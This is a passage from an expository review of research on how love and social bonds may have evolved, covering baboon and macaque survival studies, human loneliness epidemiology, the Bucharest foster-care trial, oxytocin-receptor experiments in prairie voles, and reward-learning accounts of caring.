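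Resemblance is weak evidence of a common origin, though, and the brain scans add little. The only meta-analysis to compare maternal and romantic love directly found one region of shared activity, and that finding was no longer significant after a strict statistical correction. Many of its participants were in long-established relationships. Any two rewarding relationships would probably activate some of the same regions.

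The two theories make different predictions about the first weeks of love. It would count strongly against Fisher's theory if attraction never occurred without activity in the attachment system, and against Bode's if people could be fully in love, including being preoccupied with the other person, without that activity. Some studies have found raised oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, in people a few months into a relationship. This slightly favours Bode's theory, but the studies did not check that these people were in love, and compared them only with single people.

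Felesina and Bode propose a way to test co-option with genetics. They suggest that selection did not produce new genes for love or change the proteins that existing genes make. It changed the stretches of DNA that control when and where those genes are active, so that the genes behind maternal bonding became more active in brain circuits that respond to a partner. This makes several predictions:

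- Genetic variants that make people bond strongly with their babies should also tend to make them fall more deeply in love.
- Most of these variants should lie in DNA that controls genes, rather than in the parts that code for proteins.
- The same variants should matter in men and women, so brothers and sisters should resemble each other at least a little in how they love.
- As a woman becomes preoccupied with a new baby, her preoccupation with her partner should decline.

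No genetic study has yet used a good enough measure of romantic love to test the theory that it evolved from maternal bonding. If such a study found no genetic overlap between the two, that would count against the theory, but perhaps not decisively. The genetic changes that first produced romantic love may now be the same in everyone, and studies that compare living people can only detect variants that still differ between them. Finding overlap would be ambiguous too, since a general tendency to worry about other people could affect both kinds of love. The most useful test may be to compare how different bonds look in the brain. If romantic love looks no more like maternal love than like an equally close friendship, maternal bonding was probably not its source. According to one rival theory, pair bonds evolved from friendships between apes of the same sex.

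David Haig also thinks that selection adapted the mother's bond with her young to sexual partners. In *Love, lust, and physical intimacy* (2025), he proposes that oxytocin originally helped to release eggs and sperm, and that the first form of attachment to offspring was a loss of appetite after spawning, which stopped parents from eating their young. Comparing fish species could test this. The proposal would be much weaker if the fish versions of oxytocin played no part in spawning, or had no effect on appetite in species that guard their eggs.

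### Why universal love might still be a by-product

Anthropologists looked for signs of romantic love, such as love songs and elopements, in 166 cultures and found them in 147. In nearly all the others, ethnographers do not seem to have studied romantic love. This makes it very unlikely that medieval poets or Hollywood invented love, but it does not show that love is an adaptation, because by-products can also be universal. Navels, for example, are universal because the umbilical cord leaves a scar, not because they helped people survive.

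Bode's theory suggests how romantic love could be a by-product of parental bonding. If adults have mechanisms for bonding with a baby they hold and gaze at for hours, those mechanisms might also respond to a lover they hold and gaze at in the same way, even if this never helped their ancestors survive or reproduce.

Asking people about love cannot settle why it evolved either. They can report how they feel and what they want in a marriage, but they have no special knowledge of how those feelings affected their ancestors' fitness. Their answers may also reflect the stories about love they grew up with. It would help more to know whether, in societies without contraception, people who fall in love more readily have more surviving children. Another approach is to ask why other species live in pairs.

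### Pairs, fathers and other helpers

In 2013 the zoologists Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock classified about 2,500 mammal species and found that only 9% live in pairs, whereas around 90% of bird species do. A male bird can sit on eggs and bring food, but a male mammal can't be pregnant or produce milk, so he often gains more by looking for other females.

Lukas and Clutton-Brock used the mammal family tree to show that, in almost every case, females had lived alone before pair-living evolved. Pair-living evolved where females were spread out and intolerant of one another, so that a male could not guard more than one. In the same year, the anthropologist Christopher Opie and his colleagues studied 230 primate species and reached a different conclusion. They found that infanticide by males reliably came before pair-living. Since nursing delays the next pregnancy, a male who kills another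 male's infant can father one of his own sooner, and a father who stays close can prevent this. The two teams then exchanged letters in a journal, but neither changed its conclusion.

They agree that care by fathers generally evolved after pair-living, which matters more for theories of love. Fletcher and colleagues also say that pair bonds came first and made fathers' investment possible. So the needs of slow-growing children may explain why human pair bonds became stronger or lasted longer, but probably not why mammals began to live in pairs.

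Humans fit neither pattern neatly. They form pairs inside large groups, while their closest relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, live in groups without forming pairs. Female human ancestors are therefore unlikely to have lived alone and scattered, as females do in Lukas and Clutton-Brock's model. Infanticide is a more plausible cause of human pair bonding, but this can't be tested with a single species. Because pair bonds evolved separately in different mammals, experiments on other species that form pairs are also weaker evidence about human love.

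Humans are not strictly monogamous either. About 84% of cultures allow a man to have several wives, although only 5–10% of men in those cultures do. In two hunter-gatherer societies, the !Kung and the Hadza, nearly 40% of marriages end within five years. But few children have a biological father other than the man who believes he is their father. The median rate across 36 DNA datasets was 3.3%, compared with averages of about 11% in monogamous birds and 38% in monogamous mammals.

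It is also unclear when human pair bonds began. In species where males fight over mates, they tend to be much larger than females. Some researchers think that small differences in size and other fossil evidence point to pair bonds about four million years ago. Bode cites estimates that males in much of the human lineage weighed 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as females, and that the ratio fell to today's 1.1 only by about 500,000 years ago. He suspects that pair bonds evolved in several steps.

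The theory that love kept fathers around to help their children is plausible only if those fathers made a difference. Among the Aché of Paraguay, 20% of children who lived with their father died before the age of 15, compared with more than 45% of those whose father had died or left. But the Aché may be unusual. A review of populations with little access to modern medicine found that losing a mother raised children's risk of death in every population, whereas having a father present clearly improved their survival in only 7 of 22 studies. Fletcher and colleagues object that few of these populations were hunter-gatherers, and that counting statistically significant results misses real effects in small studies.

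Their other explanation is that when a father dies, someone else, especially a grandparent, often takes over. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that this help was essential to human evolution. In her view, mothers could have babies so close together because grandmothers and other relatives helped feed and look after the children. Biologists call this cooperative breeding, and no other great ape does it. Hamilton's rule can explain why grandmothers would help, since their relatedness to a grandchild is 1/4.

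If Hrdy is right, a father was one helper among several, and selection for keeping him at home may have been weaker than the commitment theory assumes. Pair bonds could still have mattered, because when a couple stays together, the man's mother and sisters have good reason to believe that the children are related to them. A woman who kept her partner may therefore have gained his family's help as well.

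## Studies of whether social bonds help survival

If social bonds evolved because they kept individuals and their young alive, well-bonded animals should live longer, or raise more young, than others of their species. A few field projects have followed individual animals long enough to test this, and epidemiologists have collected similar records on people.

All of this research is hard to interpret because healthy animals have more energy for making friends. Friendly animals could therefore live longer even if friendship did nothing for them.

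### Friendship among baboons

Researchers have watched the baboons of Amboseli, in southern Kenya, since 1971. *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons* (Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2020) used 35 years of records on 265 adult females and 277 adult males. Baboons maintain their friendships by grooming, so the researchers measured the strength of a baboon's bonds each year by how much grooming it exchanged with its closest partners. Females whose bonds with other females were one standard deviation stronger had a 37% lower risk of death at any given age. The reduction was 31% for females' bonds with males and 28% for males' bonds with females.

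Early hardship may explain some of the link between social bonds and survival. *Cumulative early life adversity predicts longevity in wild baboons* (Tung, Archie and colleagues, 2016) reports that, among 196 female baboons at Amboseli, those who suffered three or more early misfortunes died a median of 10 years sooner. If the same misfortunes also left them with few friends, having few friends would predict early death even if it didn't cause it.

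The evidence about infants has changed more. In 2003 Joan Silk and her colleagues reported that the more sociable of 108 female baboons at Amboseli had more surviving infants, and many researchers took this as evidence that friendship raises fitness. *Reevaluating the relationship between female sociality and infant survival in wild baboons* (Creighton, Lerch and colleagues, 2025), which Silk co-wrote, undermined that finding.

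The problem is that female baboons are attracted to young infants and groom their mothers, so a mother can look more sociable just because her infant lived. Suppose that every mother takes part in 10 grooming sessions a month while she has a young infant and 4 a month otherwise. In the six months after giving birth, a mother whose infant survives will have 60 sessions, while a mother whose infant dies after two months will have only 36.

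Creighton and colleagues studied records on more than 800 infants, about a fifth of whom died before their first birthday, and found that the link between a mother's grooming and her infant's survival depends on when grooming is measured. When they measured it over the six months after birth, mothers who scored one standard deviation higher for grooming with other females had 19% lower odds of losing their infant. When they measured it over the six months before the infant's death or first birthday, mothers who scored one standard deviation higher had 45% higher odds. In this second comparison, the surviving infants were six to twelve months old and had lost much of their appeal to other females, so their mothers looked less sociable. When the researchers compared mothers whose infants were the same age, both links disappeared.

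The preprint of the paper, *Re-evaluating the relationship between female social bonds and infant survival* (2024), also repeats the 2003 analysis with 295 females. The effect was less than a third of its original size. It shrank by another two-thirds, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers excluded periods in which a mother had an infant under a year old.

Friendship could still increase a female baboon's fitness by keeping her alive to breed again. Creighton and colleagues built a model of the baboon life cycle in which sociability could affect both a mother's survival and her infants'. Unless the effect on the mother's survival was very weak, it almost entirely determined whether sociability increased her fitness. So selection could favour friendships that lengthen a mother's life even if they put her infants at some risk, for example from rough handling by other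 females.

Results from other species are mixed. SciTechDaily describes a study of chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, in which females with more social connections before giving birth were more likely to raise surviving infants. Measuring connections before birth avoids counting those that the infants themselves attracted, although healthier females might still be better connected and better mothers. Among white-faced capuchins, the infants of the best-bonded mothers survive better in peaceful times but worse when a new male takes over the group. Thompson and Cords (2018), in *Stronger social bonds do not always predict greater longevity*, followed 83 female blue monkeys and found a higher risk of death among those that had strong bonds but kept changing partners. According to the review *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change*, more sociable female kangaroos reproduce less.

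### Macaques before and after a hurricane

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico where about 1,500 rhesus macaques live. Temperatures in the open now regularly exceed 40°C, and shade, which is about 7°C cooler, is scarce.

Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, found that rhesus macaques fought less, though they are among the most quarrelsome primates and might have been expected to fight over the shade. In the following year they were also more than three times as likely to be within two metres of another monkey, and they remained more tolerant for the five years of the study.

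This tolerance seems to have saved lives. Of 431 adults that the researchers followed after the hurricane, 155 died. An animal's risk of death was 43% lower for each additional 13 or so monkeys it spent time near (one standard deviation). Closeness in the afternoon, when shade matters most, predicted survival better than closeness in the morning. Before the hurricane, 111 of 617 adults died, and the researchers found no evidence that closeness affected survival.

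The study may have missed a small benefit before the hurricane, since there were fewer deaths then. Its measure is also closer to tolerating neighbours than to friendship, and the monkeys did not consistently groom each other more after the storm. But this is better evidence of a causal effect than most field studies offer, because if sociable macaques had simply been healthier, they should have lived longer before the hurricane too.

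Besides helping with shade, company could help macaques avoid injury. In *Reduced injury risk links sociality to survival in a group-living primate*, Pavez-Fox, Kimock and colleagues (2022) analysed ten years of data, including more than 1,000 injuries, and found that injury tripled a macaque's risk of death. They argue that sociable animals live longer partly because they are less likely to get hurt.

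### Lonely people die sooner

The best-known human evidence is *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (2010), a meta-analysis by Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton of 148 studies with more than 300,000 participants. They found that people with stronger relationships had 50% better odds of surviving to the end of a study. If half of the people with weak relationships survived, for example, about 60% of those with strong ones would. They concluded that relationships influence the risk of death about as much as smoking does. *Social isolation and all-cause mortality*, a Danish cohort study, cites a later meta-analysis that found about 30% higher mortality among isolated people.

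In June 2025 the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection reported that about one in six people worldwide were lonely, and linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year. Loneliness may not have caused all of these deaths, since illness might make people lonely, or poverty might make them both lonely and ill. More studies of the same kind would do little to resolve this. The review *Social Support and Longevity* already counted 1,187 in the meta-analyses it covered.

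An effect of social bonds on health is at least plausible. Delgado, Fareri and Chang (2023) write in *Characterizing the mechanisms of social connection* that even holding someone's hand can dampen the body's response to stress.

In *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026) combined three methods to find out how much of the association is causal. They mostly used UK Biobank, a database of several hundred thousand British volunteers. They first looked for correlations, adjusting for other differences between people. They then compared siblings, who share parents and usually a childhood home. Both lonely people and isolated people had a higher risk of death than their own siblings. This makes upbringing an unlikely explanation, but a sibling who is already ill may become lonely as a result.

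The third method, Mendelian randomisation, uses the fact that children inherit a random half of each parent's genes. Some genetic variants make people slightly more likely to be lonely. If loneliness causes heart disease, people with these variants should have more of it, and dividing a variant's effect on heart disease by its effect on loneliness gives the size of the causal effect. For example, if a variant raises the chance of being lonely by 1 percentage point and the chance of heart disease by 0.1 points, loneliness would raise the risk of heart disease by 10 points. This assumes that the variant affects the heart only through loneliness, which is a strong assumption because genes influence loneliness so indirectly. And because the effects of such variants are tiny, small errors in measuring them become large errors in the estimate.

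All three methods suggested that loneliness makes people more depressed and more likely to have several illnesses at once. Results were inconsistent for every specific physical disease that Hilliard and colleagues examined, including coronary artery disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes. The correlation between loneliness and stroke, for example, faded once they took account of disability and childhood adversity. An earlier genetic study found effects of loneliness on only 6 of 26 conditions, including depression, asthma and sleep apnoea. Depression in turn makes people lonelier. Another genetic study, *Phenome-wide investigation of health outcomes associated with genetic predisposition to loneliness*, found some evidence that a higher body mass index does too.

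The genetic estimate for death itself was too imprecise to be useful, so loneliness may well shorten lives. But the comparison with smoking is based on a correlation and probably exaggerates how much an extra friend would lengthen someone's life.

### Harlow's monkeys and Bowlby's theory

In the 1950s many psychologists thought that babies loved their mothers because their mothers fed them. The psychologist Harry Harlow tested this by taking newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even when only the wire mother provided milk, the infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Harlow also raised monkeys in isolation, which left them severely disturbed, and some of the females later neglected or attacked their own infants. These cruel experiments showed that infant monkeys want contact for reasons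 other than food. They did not show that contact keeps infants alive, because Harlow's monkeys were safe from predators and had plenty to eat.

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that ancestral infants who strayed from their carers were likely to be eaten, so natural selection favoured infants who cried when left alone, clung when frightened and followed a familiar adult. His attachment theory predicted that babies would form bonds with particular carers, whether or not those people fed them, and that losing a carer or never having one would do lasting harm. He also thought that children learn from their first relationships what to expect of other people, and that these expectations, which he called "internal working models", guide their relationships for the rest of their lives.

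### The Bucharest experiment

These predictions are hard to test by comparing adopted children with children who stay in orphanages. As AJP Audio's *Dr. Lucy King and Dr. Kathryn Humphreys* (2023) explains, families may choose to adopt the children who are already doing best. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, avoided this problem by randomly assigning children to foster care or institutional care. It remains the only randomised trial to compare the two.

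The researchers screened 187 young children in Romanian institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew the names of the other 136 from a hat, assigning 68 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual". Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the team recruited and paid 56 foster families. The children were about 22 months old on average. The study did not require any child to stay in an institution, and all but 13 of the care-as-usual group had moved to families by the age of 18. The trial therefore mostly compares joining a family early with joining one later.

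*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines 7,088 observations of these children from age two and a half to 18. The table shows the average effect of assignment to foster care, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of foster care |
|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher |
| Physical size | 0.28 higher |
| Rarely seeking or accepting comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | 0.61 lower |
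| Being too friendly with strangers (disinhibited social engagement disorder) | 0.35 lower |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 lower |
| Aggression and similar problems | 0.15 lower (not significant) |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.05 lower (not significant) |

The largest effect was on whether children turned to anyone for comfort, as Bowlby would have expected. The benefits were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood, even though more than half of the foster children had left their original foster family by then. However, foster children also got more conversation, play and individual attention. The trial shows that families are better for young children than institutions, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the bond itself.

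Bowlby's idea about lasting expectations has less support. Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, asked the participants at 16 to make up stories from prompts such as a failed maths test, and scored how much the characters comforted and helped each other. On a seven-point scale, the foster care group averaged 3.79 and the care-as-usual group 3.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality of the participants' care at 8 and 12 predicted their scores better than the quality of their care as toddlers did. This suggests that people keep revising what they expect of others, at least into adolescence.

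Foster care has not clearly improved physical health in adulthood either. Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* that, at age 22, people assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those assigned to care as usual. The researchers had expected the foster care group to be at lower risk of heart disease and diabetes. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the result may not replicate.

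### Long life and many descendants

Even if social bonds lengthen life today, that doesn't show that they evolved because they increased reproduction in the past. Macaques on Cayo Santiago that tolerated each other were more likely to survive after 2017, but just a few years earlier tolerance had no detectable benefit. Someone who studied only the later period might have concluded that tolerance evolved because it keeps macaques alive. In rich countries, most people now die long after they have finished having children. A friendship that keeps a woman alive from 75 to 80 doesn't change how many children she has, though she may help her grandchildren.

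Selection can also favour a bond that shortens the carer's life. In an invented example, females have one infant every two years. Devoted mothers live for 10 years as adults and have five infants, of which 60% survive. Neglectful mothers live for 14 years and have seven, of which 30% survive. The devoted mothers raise 3 young on average and the neglectful ones 2.1, so devotion spreads even though it takes four years off a mother's life. *Differential effects of early life adversity*, another study of Cayo Santiago, notes that reproduction does take a great deal of energy from females there. By Hamilton's rule, selection can also favour caring for other relatives even when it shortens the carer's life.

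Survival is tied much more closely to fitness in infants than in adults, because an infant that dies leaves no descendants. A mother's death also greatly endangers her children. An infant's attachment to its carer is therefore a more convincing example than adult friendship of a bond that evolved because it kept someone alive.

What people value is a separate question from what helps them survive. Hilliard and colleagues found that isolation makes people less happy and makes their lives feel less meaningful, and these results were more consistent than any they found for physical disease. But people don't usually love their friends in order to be happier or live longer. A father who gives his daughter a kidney accepts some risk to his own health, and he would not think he had made a mistake if he learned that it had shortened his life by a year.

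## Brain experiments on attachment and reward

Brain experiments can test Machin's claim of "chemical bribery." Most of these experiments use prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. Biologists trapping them in the wild often caught a male and a female in the same trap, but they caught meadow voles, a closely related species, singly.

Laboratories measure a vole's bond with the partner preference test, which *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (Johnson, Zweig and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Researchers house a male and a female together for an hour to a week. They then tether the partner at one end of a three-chambered box and a stranger of the same sex at the other, let the test vole move freely between them for three hours, and time how long it huddles with each. Prairie voles usually spend much longer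 with their partner, while voles of species that don't form pairs show no such preference.

The result of the partner preference test depends as much on how a vole treats strangers as on how it treats its partner, so the test doesn't measure love. If one vole huddles with its partner for 60 minutes and with a stranger for 10, and another huddles with each for 60, only the first shows a preference, although both spent equally long with their partners. A drug that only made voles friendlier to strangers could therefore look as if it had destroyed their bonds with their partners.

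### The case for oxytocin

Until 2023, the usual explanation of the preference went roughly like this. When voles mate, their brains release oxytocin, a hormone that also helps with birth and nursing. It acts together with dopamine, a chemical that helps make things seem worth pursuing, in the nucleus accumbens, a region that deals with reward and motivation. Because this happens while the vole is smelling and touching one particular animal, the vole comes to find that animal rewarding.

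Part of the evidence came from comparing species. Oxytocin mainly affects cells that have a receptor for it. According to the review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more of these receptors in the accumbens and other reward areas than montane voles, which are polygamous. But the two species differ in other ways, so the comparison could not show that the receptors caused the bonding.

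Experiments gave stronger evidence. Another review, *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, reports that infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles made them prefer their partner to a stranger, and that adding a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevented this. When researchers used a virus to add these receptors to the accumbens, females became more affectionate towards their partners. Vasopressin, a close chemical relative of oxytocin, also seemed to matter in males. Blocking one of its receptors before mating could stop males from preferring their partner and from attacking strangers.

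### Bonding without the receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used CRISPR gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors. After a week with a normal mate, both sexes in all three lines preferred their partner to a stranger, although the researchers had expected them to be unable to form pairs. The voles also generally attacked strangers as normal voles do, but males of one line did not clearly do so.

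The altered voles also cared for their pups. Mice without the receptor cannot release milk, so all their pups soon die, but some of the altered vole mothers raised pups to weaning. These mothers weaned fewer pups than normal mothers did, and the pups weighed less. So the receptor probably matters a good deal to a female's fitness, even if she can form a bond without it.

Researchers have disagreed about why blocking the receptor with drugs prevented bonding when deleting it did not. Devanand Manoli, one of the leaders of the 2023 study, suspects that the drugs also affected other molecules. Larry Young, who had studied oxytocin in voles for decades and whose own group got the same result with edited voles, told Science News Explores, in *Prairie voles can couple up even without the ‘love hormone’*, that the usual drug is too selective for that. He thought the timing mattered more. The drugs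 cut off oxytocin's effects in adult brains that had developed with them, whereas the edited voles' brains had developed without them and may have adapted to their absence.

If Young was right, the brain must have developed another way to form the same bond as it matured. Vasopressin receptors are the obvious candidate, because oxytocin and vasopressin differ in only two of their nine amino acids and each can bind to the other's receptors. Berendzen and colleagues suggest testing voles that lack both types of receptor.

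Manoli argues that pairing is so important to the survival of prairie voles that it is unlikely to depend on a single molecule. But the second route could be a by-product of the similarity between the two hormones, which would tend to make them bind to each other's receptors even if selection had not favored a backup.

### Slower bonds and weaker friendships

In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (2025), Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues also tested voles without the oxytocin receptor after less than a week with a partner. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those points, but females did after a full day and males after seven. This fits earlier experiments in which blocking the receptor for only the first few hours delayed bonding. Even after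 bonding, females without the receptor were friendlier to unfamiliar males than normal females were. Sharma and colleagues conclude that preferring a partner and rejecting others are separate parts of a pair bond.

A later study from the same laboratory makes the delay in females less certain. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) found that ten females without the receptor preferred their partners after six hours, just as normal females did. They also tended to avoid the strange male, whereas those in the earlier study had huddled with strangers more than normal females did. The results for males were closer to the earlier ones. After five days, all ten normal males preferred their partners, but only five of the nine males without the receptor clearly did, and three strongly preferred the stranger. In groups this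 small, a few unusual animals could account for the disagreement about females. The voles in the later study had also had brain surgery.

Long and colleagues still think that oxytocin speeds up bonding. This could matter a great deal in the wild, where mates are scarce when there are few voles, whereas laboratory voles are given a mate and a week without rivals.

The delay is clearer in friendships. Prairie voles also form lasting attachments to others of their own sex, which Annaliese Beery's group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025). According to Robert Sanders's account for the university, normal voles preferred a companion to a stranger after about a day together. Voles without the receptor showed no preference by then and took up to a week to form one.

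The researchers then put voles that had lived together for a long time into connected rooms with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their companions at first and mingled later, while the altered voles mingled from the start.

Beery's group also made voles press a lever to reach another vole. Normal females worked harder to reach a friend or a mate than a stranger. Females without the oxytocin receptor still worked harder for a mate, but they pressed about as often for a stranger as for a friend. They were also less likely to avoid or attack strangers. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are. It probably affects both, since her group also found that the voles without the receptor got less reward from company in general.

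In Machin's account, the same few chemicals reward people for bonds with mates, children and friends. In voles, at least, one of these chemicals, oxytocin, matters more to some bonds than to others. Friendships suffered more than mating bonds when voles lacked the oxytocin receptor, so "love hormone" is a poor name for it. The experiments may understate oxytocin's role in normal voles. The neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson told The Transmitter, in *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, that nobody knows how far a brain that has lacked the receptor gene since birth compensates for the loss.

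More oxytocin activity does not always mean a stronger preference. Johnson and colleagues gave male voles a drug that activates the oxytocin receptor. The drug helped males form a preference for a female when they received it before spending four hours with her. But when males received it after those four hours, just before the test, the nine treated males showed no significant preference, while the eight untreated males did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that active receptors signal the presence of a companion. If so, a treated male might have less reason to seek out his partner because his brain already registers company. With so few animals, though, the test could have missed a weak preference, and the treated males did show a small one in the first half of the test.

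Beery suspects that in voles, friendship came before pair bonding. Most of the vole species her group has tested in early trials prefer familiar companions of their own sex, but only a couple of them are monogamous. If she is right, vole pair bonds may have evolved from friendship, whereas Bode thinks human romantic love evolved from the bond between mothers and infants. Both could be correct, because pair bonds evolved separately in voles and humans. For the same reason, vole experiments offer only clues about human bonds.

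### Partners, strangers and the accumbens

If bonds can form without oxytocin receptors, partners might become rewarding in some other way. Long and colleagues recorded activity in the accumbens by giving its neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active and measuring the light through an optical fibre.

Losing the receptor had different effects in the two sexes. Females without it spent less time than normal females in contact with a male they had just met, and their accumbens responded less when they sniffed his hindquarters. Males without it spent more time than normal males in contact with a new female and never attacked her, but their accumbens activity was about normal. So oxytocin seems to make females more welcoming to a possible mate and males more wary.

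The receptor made much less difference once voles had bonded. In both sexes, with or without the receptor, the nucleus accumbens was more active when a vole sniffed its familiar partner than when the two first met. So a partner can come to produce a stronger response in this reward region even without the receptor that was thought to link partners with reward.

But a stronger response to the partner may not be what keeps a normal male with her. Normal males varied widely in how differently they responded to their partner and to a stranger, but this did not predict how long they spent with their partner, although it did in males without the receptor. Long and colleagues suggest that oxytocin normally steers males towards the same bonded behaviour whatever their early reactions to a female. That idea rests on very few animals. Their comparison of how future "faithful" and "unfaithful" males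 behaved at a first meeting had only three males in each group.

The recordings also combined the activity of many kinds of neuron, which could hide important changes. An experiment on mandarin voles, another species that forms pairs, looked separately at two kinds, called D1 and D2 neurons after the dopamine receptors they carry. eLife's *A dopamine bond* reports that the voles released more dopamine in the accumbens after pairing up. When they sniffed their partners, their D1 neurons became more active and their D2 neurons less active. These changes would partly cancel out in a recording that combined the two.

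*The neuroscience of unmet social needs* (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2019) associates dopamine with wanting, whereas the eLife summary describes it as triggering pleasure, which may not be its main role. The paper cites experiments on rats in which opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens made company rewarding. A vole whose dopamine rises near its partner may therefore strongly want to stay there without enjoying it much. If the same is true of people, they could stay bonded without the regular "hit of joy" that Machin describes.

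Reward also can't attach an animal to one partner unless the animal can recognise that partner later. According to *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress*, mice born without oxytocin fail to recognise their littermates even after meeting them repeatedly, but recognise them when researchers give them the hormone. Such an animal might show no preference between two others in a test because both seem new to it. In unpublished work that The Transmitter describes, researchers in Japan stimulated voles' neurons running from part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to the accumbens. The voles then favoured a cage-mate they had previously liked less over an established friend.

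### Ten hours alone

Animals may also seek company partly to relieve the unpleasantness of isolation. Tomova and colleagues describe isolated rats that learned to press a bar just to touch another rat, and pressed more when it gave them more contact. In mice, the motive to end isolation seems to depend on different neurons from those that make company rewarding. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* reports that certain dopamine neurons in the brainstem responded more strongly to another mouse after a period alone, and that activating them made mice more interested in company.

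Tomova (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, reports an experiment in which 40 sociable adults each spent a day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they fasted, also for ten hours, and on a third they did neither. Each evening they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of flowers, their favourite foods and their favourite social activities.

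After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than they had before. They rated their craving for company at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for food after fasting. In a later experiment, reported in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, going without food had almost twice as large an effect on hunger as isolation had on loneliness.

Tomova's team focused on a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons and responds when people crave food or drugs, especially the spots most sensitive to reward and novelty in each person. In those spots, social pictures produced a stronger response after isolation than after fasting, and the reverse was true for food pictures. The pattern of activity for social pictures after isolation was also more like the pattern for food in hungry people than the pattern for food on the ordinary day.

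The resemblance to hunger is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers analysed the whole anatomically defined region, isolation did not significantly raise the response to social pictures compared with fasting. The response to social pictures was also not significantly stronger after isolation than on the ordinary day, but the response to food fell. Isolation may therefore narrow people's interests to company without making company more exciting than usual.

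The team also trained a computer program to tell, from a hungry person's midbrain activity, whether they were looking at food or flowers, then used it to distinguish social pictures from flowers. After isolation it was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it did almost as well on the ordinary day, at 53%. Outside the midbrain, fasting mainly increased the response to food in the accumbens, while isolation increased the response to social pictures in a neighbouring region, the caudate nucleus.

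The psychologist John Cacioppo proposed that loneliness evolved to drive people back to company, as hunger drives them to food. The scans are compatible with his proposal, but they can't show that selection favoured loneliness for this reason, or even that the response to company is innate. The participants were between 18 and 40, and the pictures showed things like cheesy pasta and joking with friends. People learn to want cheesy pasta in particular, and over the years they could also have learned to want company because it so often brought them food, help and fun.

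## How reward signals could give rise to human values

A simple theory of how people learn to want things fits on one line:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

*V* is how much reward the brain expects from something, and *r* is the reward it actually gets. α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the brain learns. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old *V*, so *V* rises after a larger reward than expected and falls after a smaller one.

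Suppose a toddler hugs her father whenever she smiles at him, and each hug gives him an innate reward of 1. If α is 0.5 and the smile starts out worth nothing to him, its value rises to 0.5 after the first hug, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. If the hugs then stop, *r* is 0, and each further smile halves the value, to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11.

Love doesn't seem to fade this way. Fathers still care about daughters who no longer hug them, and twenty years after her husband's death, a widow may still do what he would have wanted. Either they keep getting some other reward, or something besides this rule keeps the value from falling.

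*V* also differs from a human value, because people don't always endorse their desire for what they find rewarding. A smoker's brain may predict a lot of reward from a cigarette that the smoker wishes he didn't want.

### Learning to care about a cartoon character

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (Zhang and Hackel) tested whether reward can teach people empathy, in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Wachtel (2025) describes the method in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, written for the University of Southern California, where the researchers work. Participants watched scenes of a cartoon character, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell, which meant a gain or loss for the participant. For some participants the character's happiness predicted gains, and for others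 it predicted losses.

People who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even when they could no longer gain from it. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character. They were more likely than the others to pick a card the character would like, or they hesitated longer before picking a different one, even when choosing the character's favourite meant losing points.

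The participants had never seen the new scenes paired with money, so they seem to have attached value to the character's happiness and not just to a particular picture of a smile. But they were all adults who already knew what happiness was and presumably cared about other people. The experiments show that reward can strengthen or weaken existing empathy, which is easier than creating it.

The learning rule could still hold even though empathy outlasted the payments. If the learning rate α is 0.05 instead of 0.5, more than a third of the learned value remains after 20 unrewarded scenes. A better test would show people hundreds of unrewarded scenes, or bring them back a month later.

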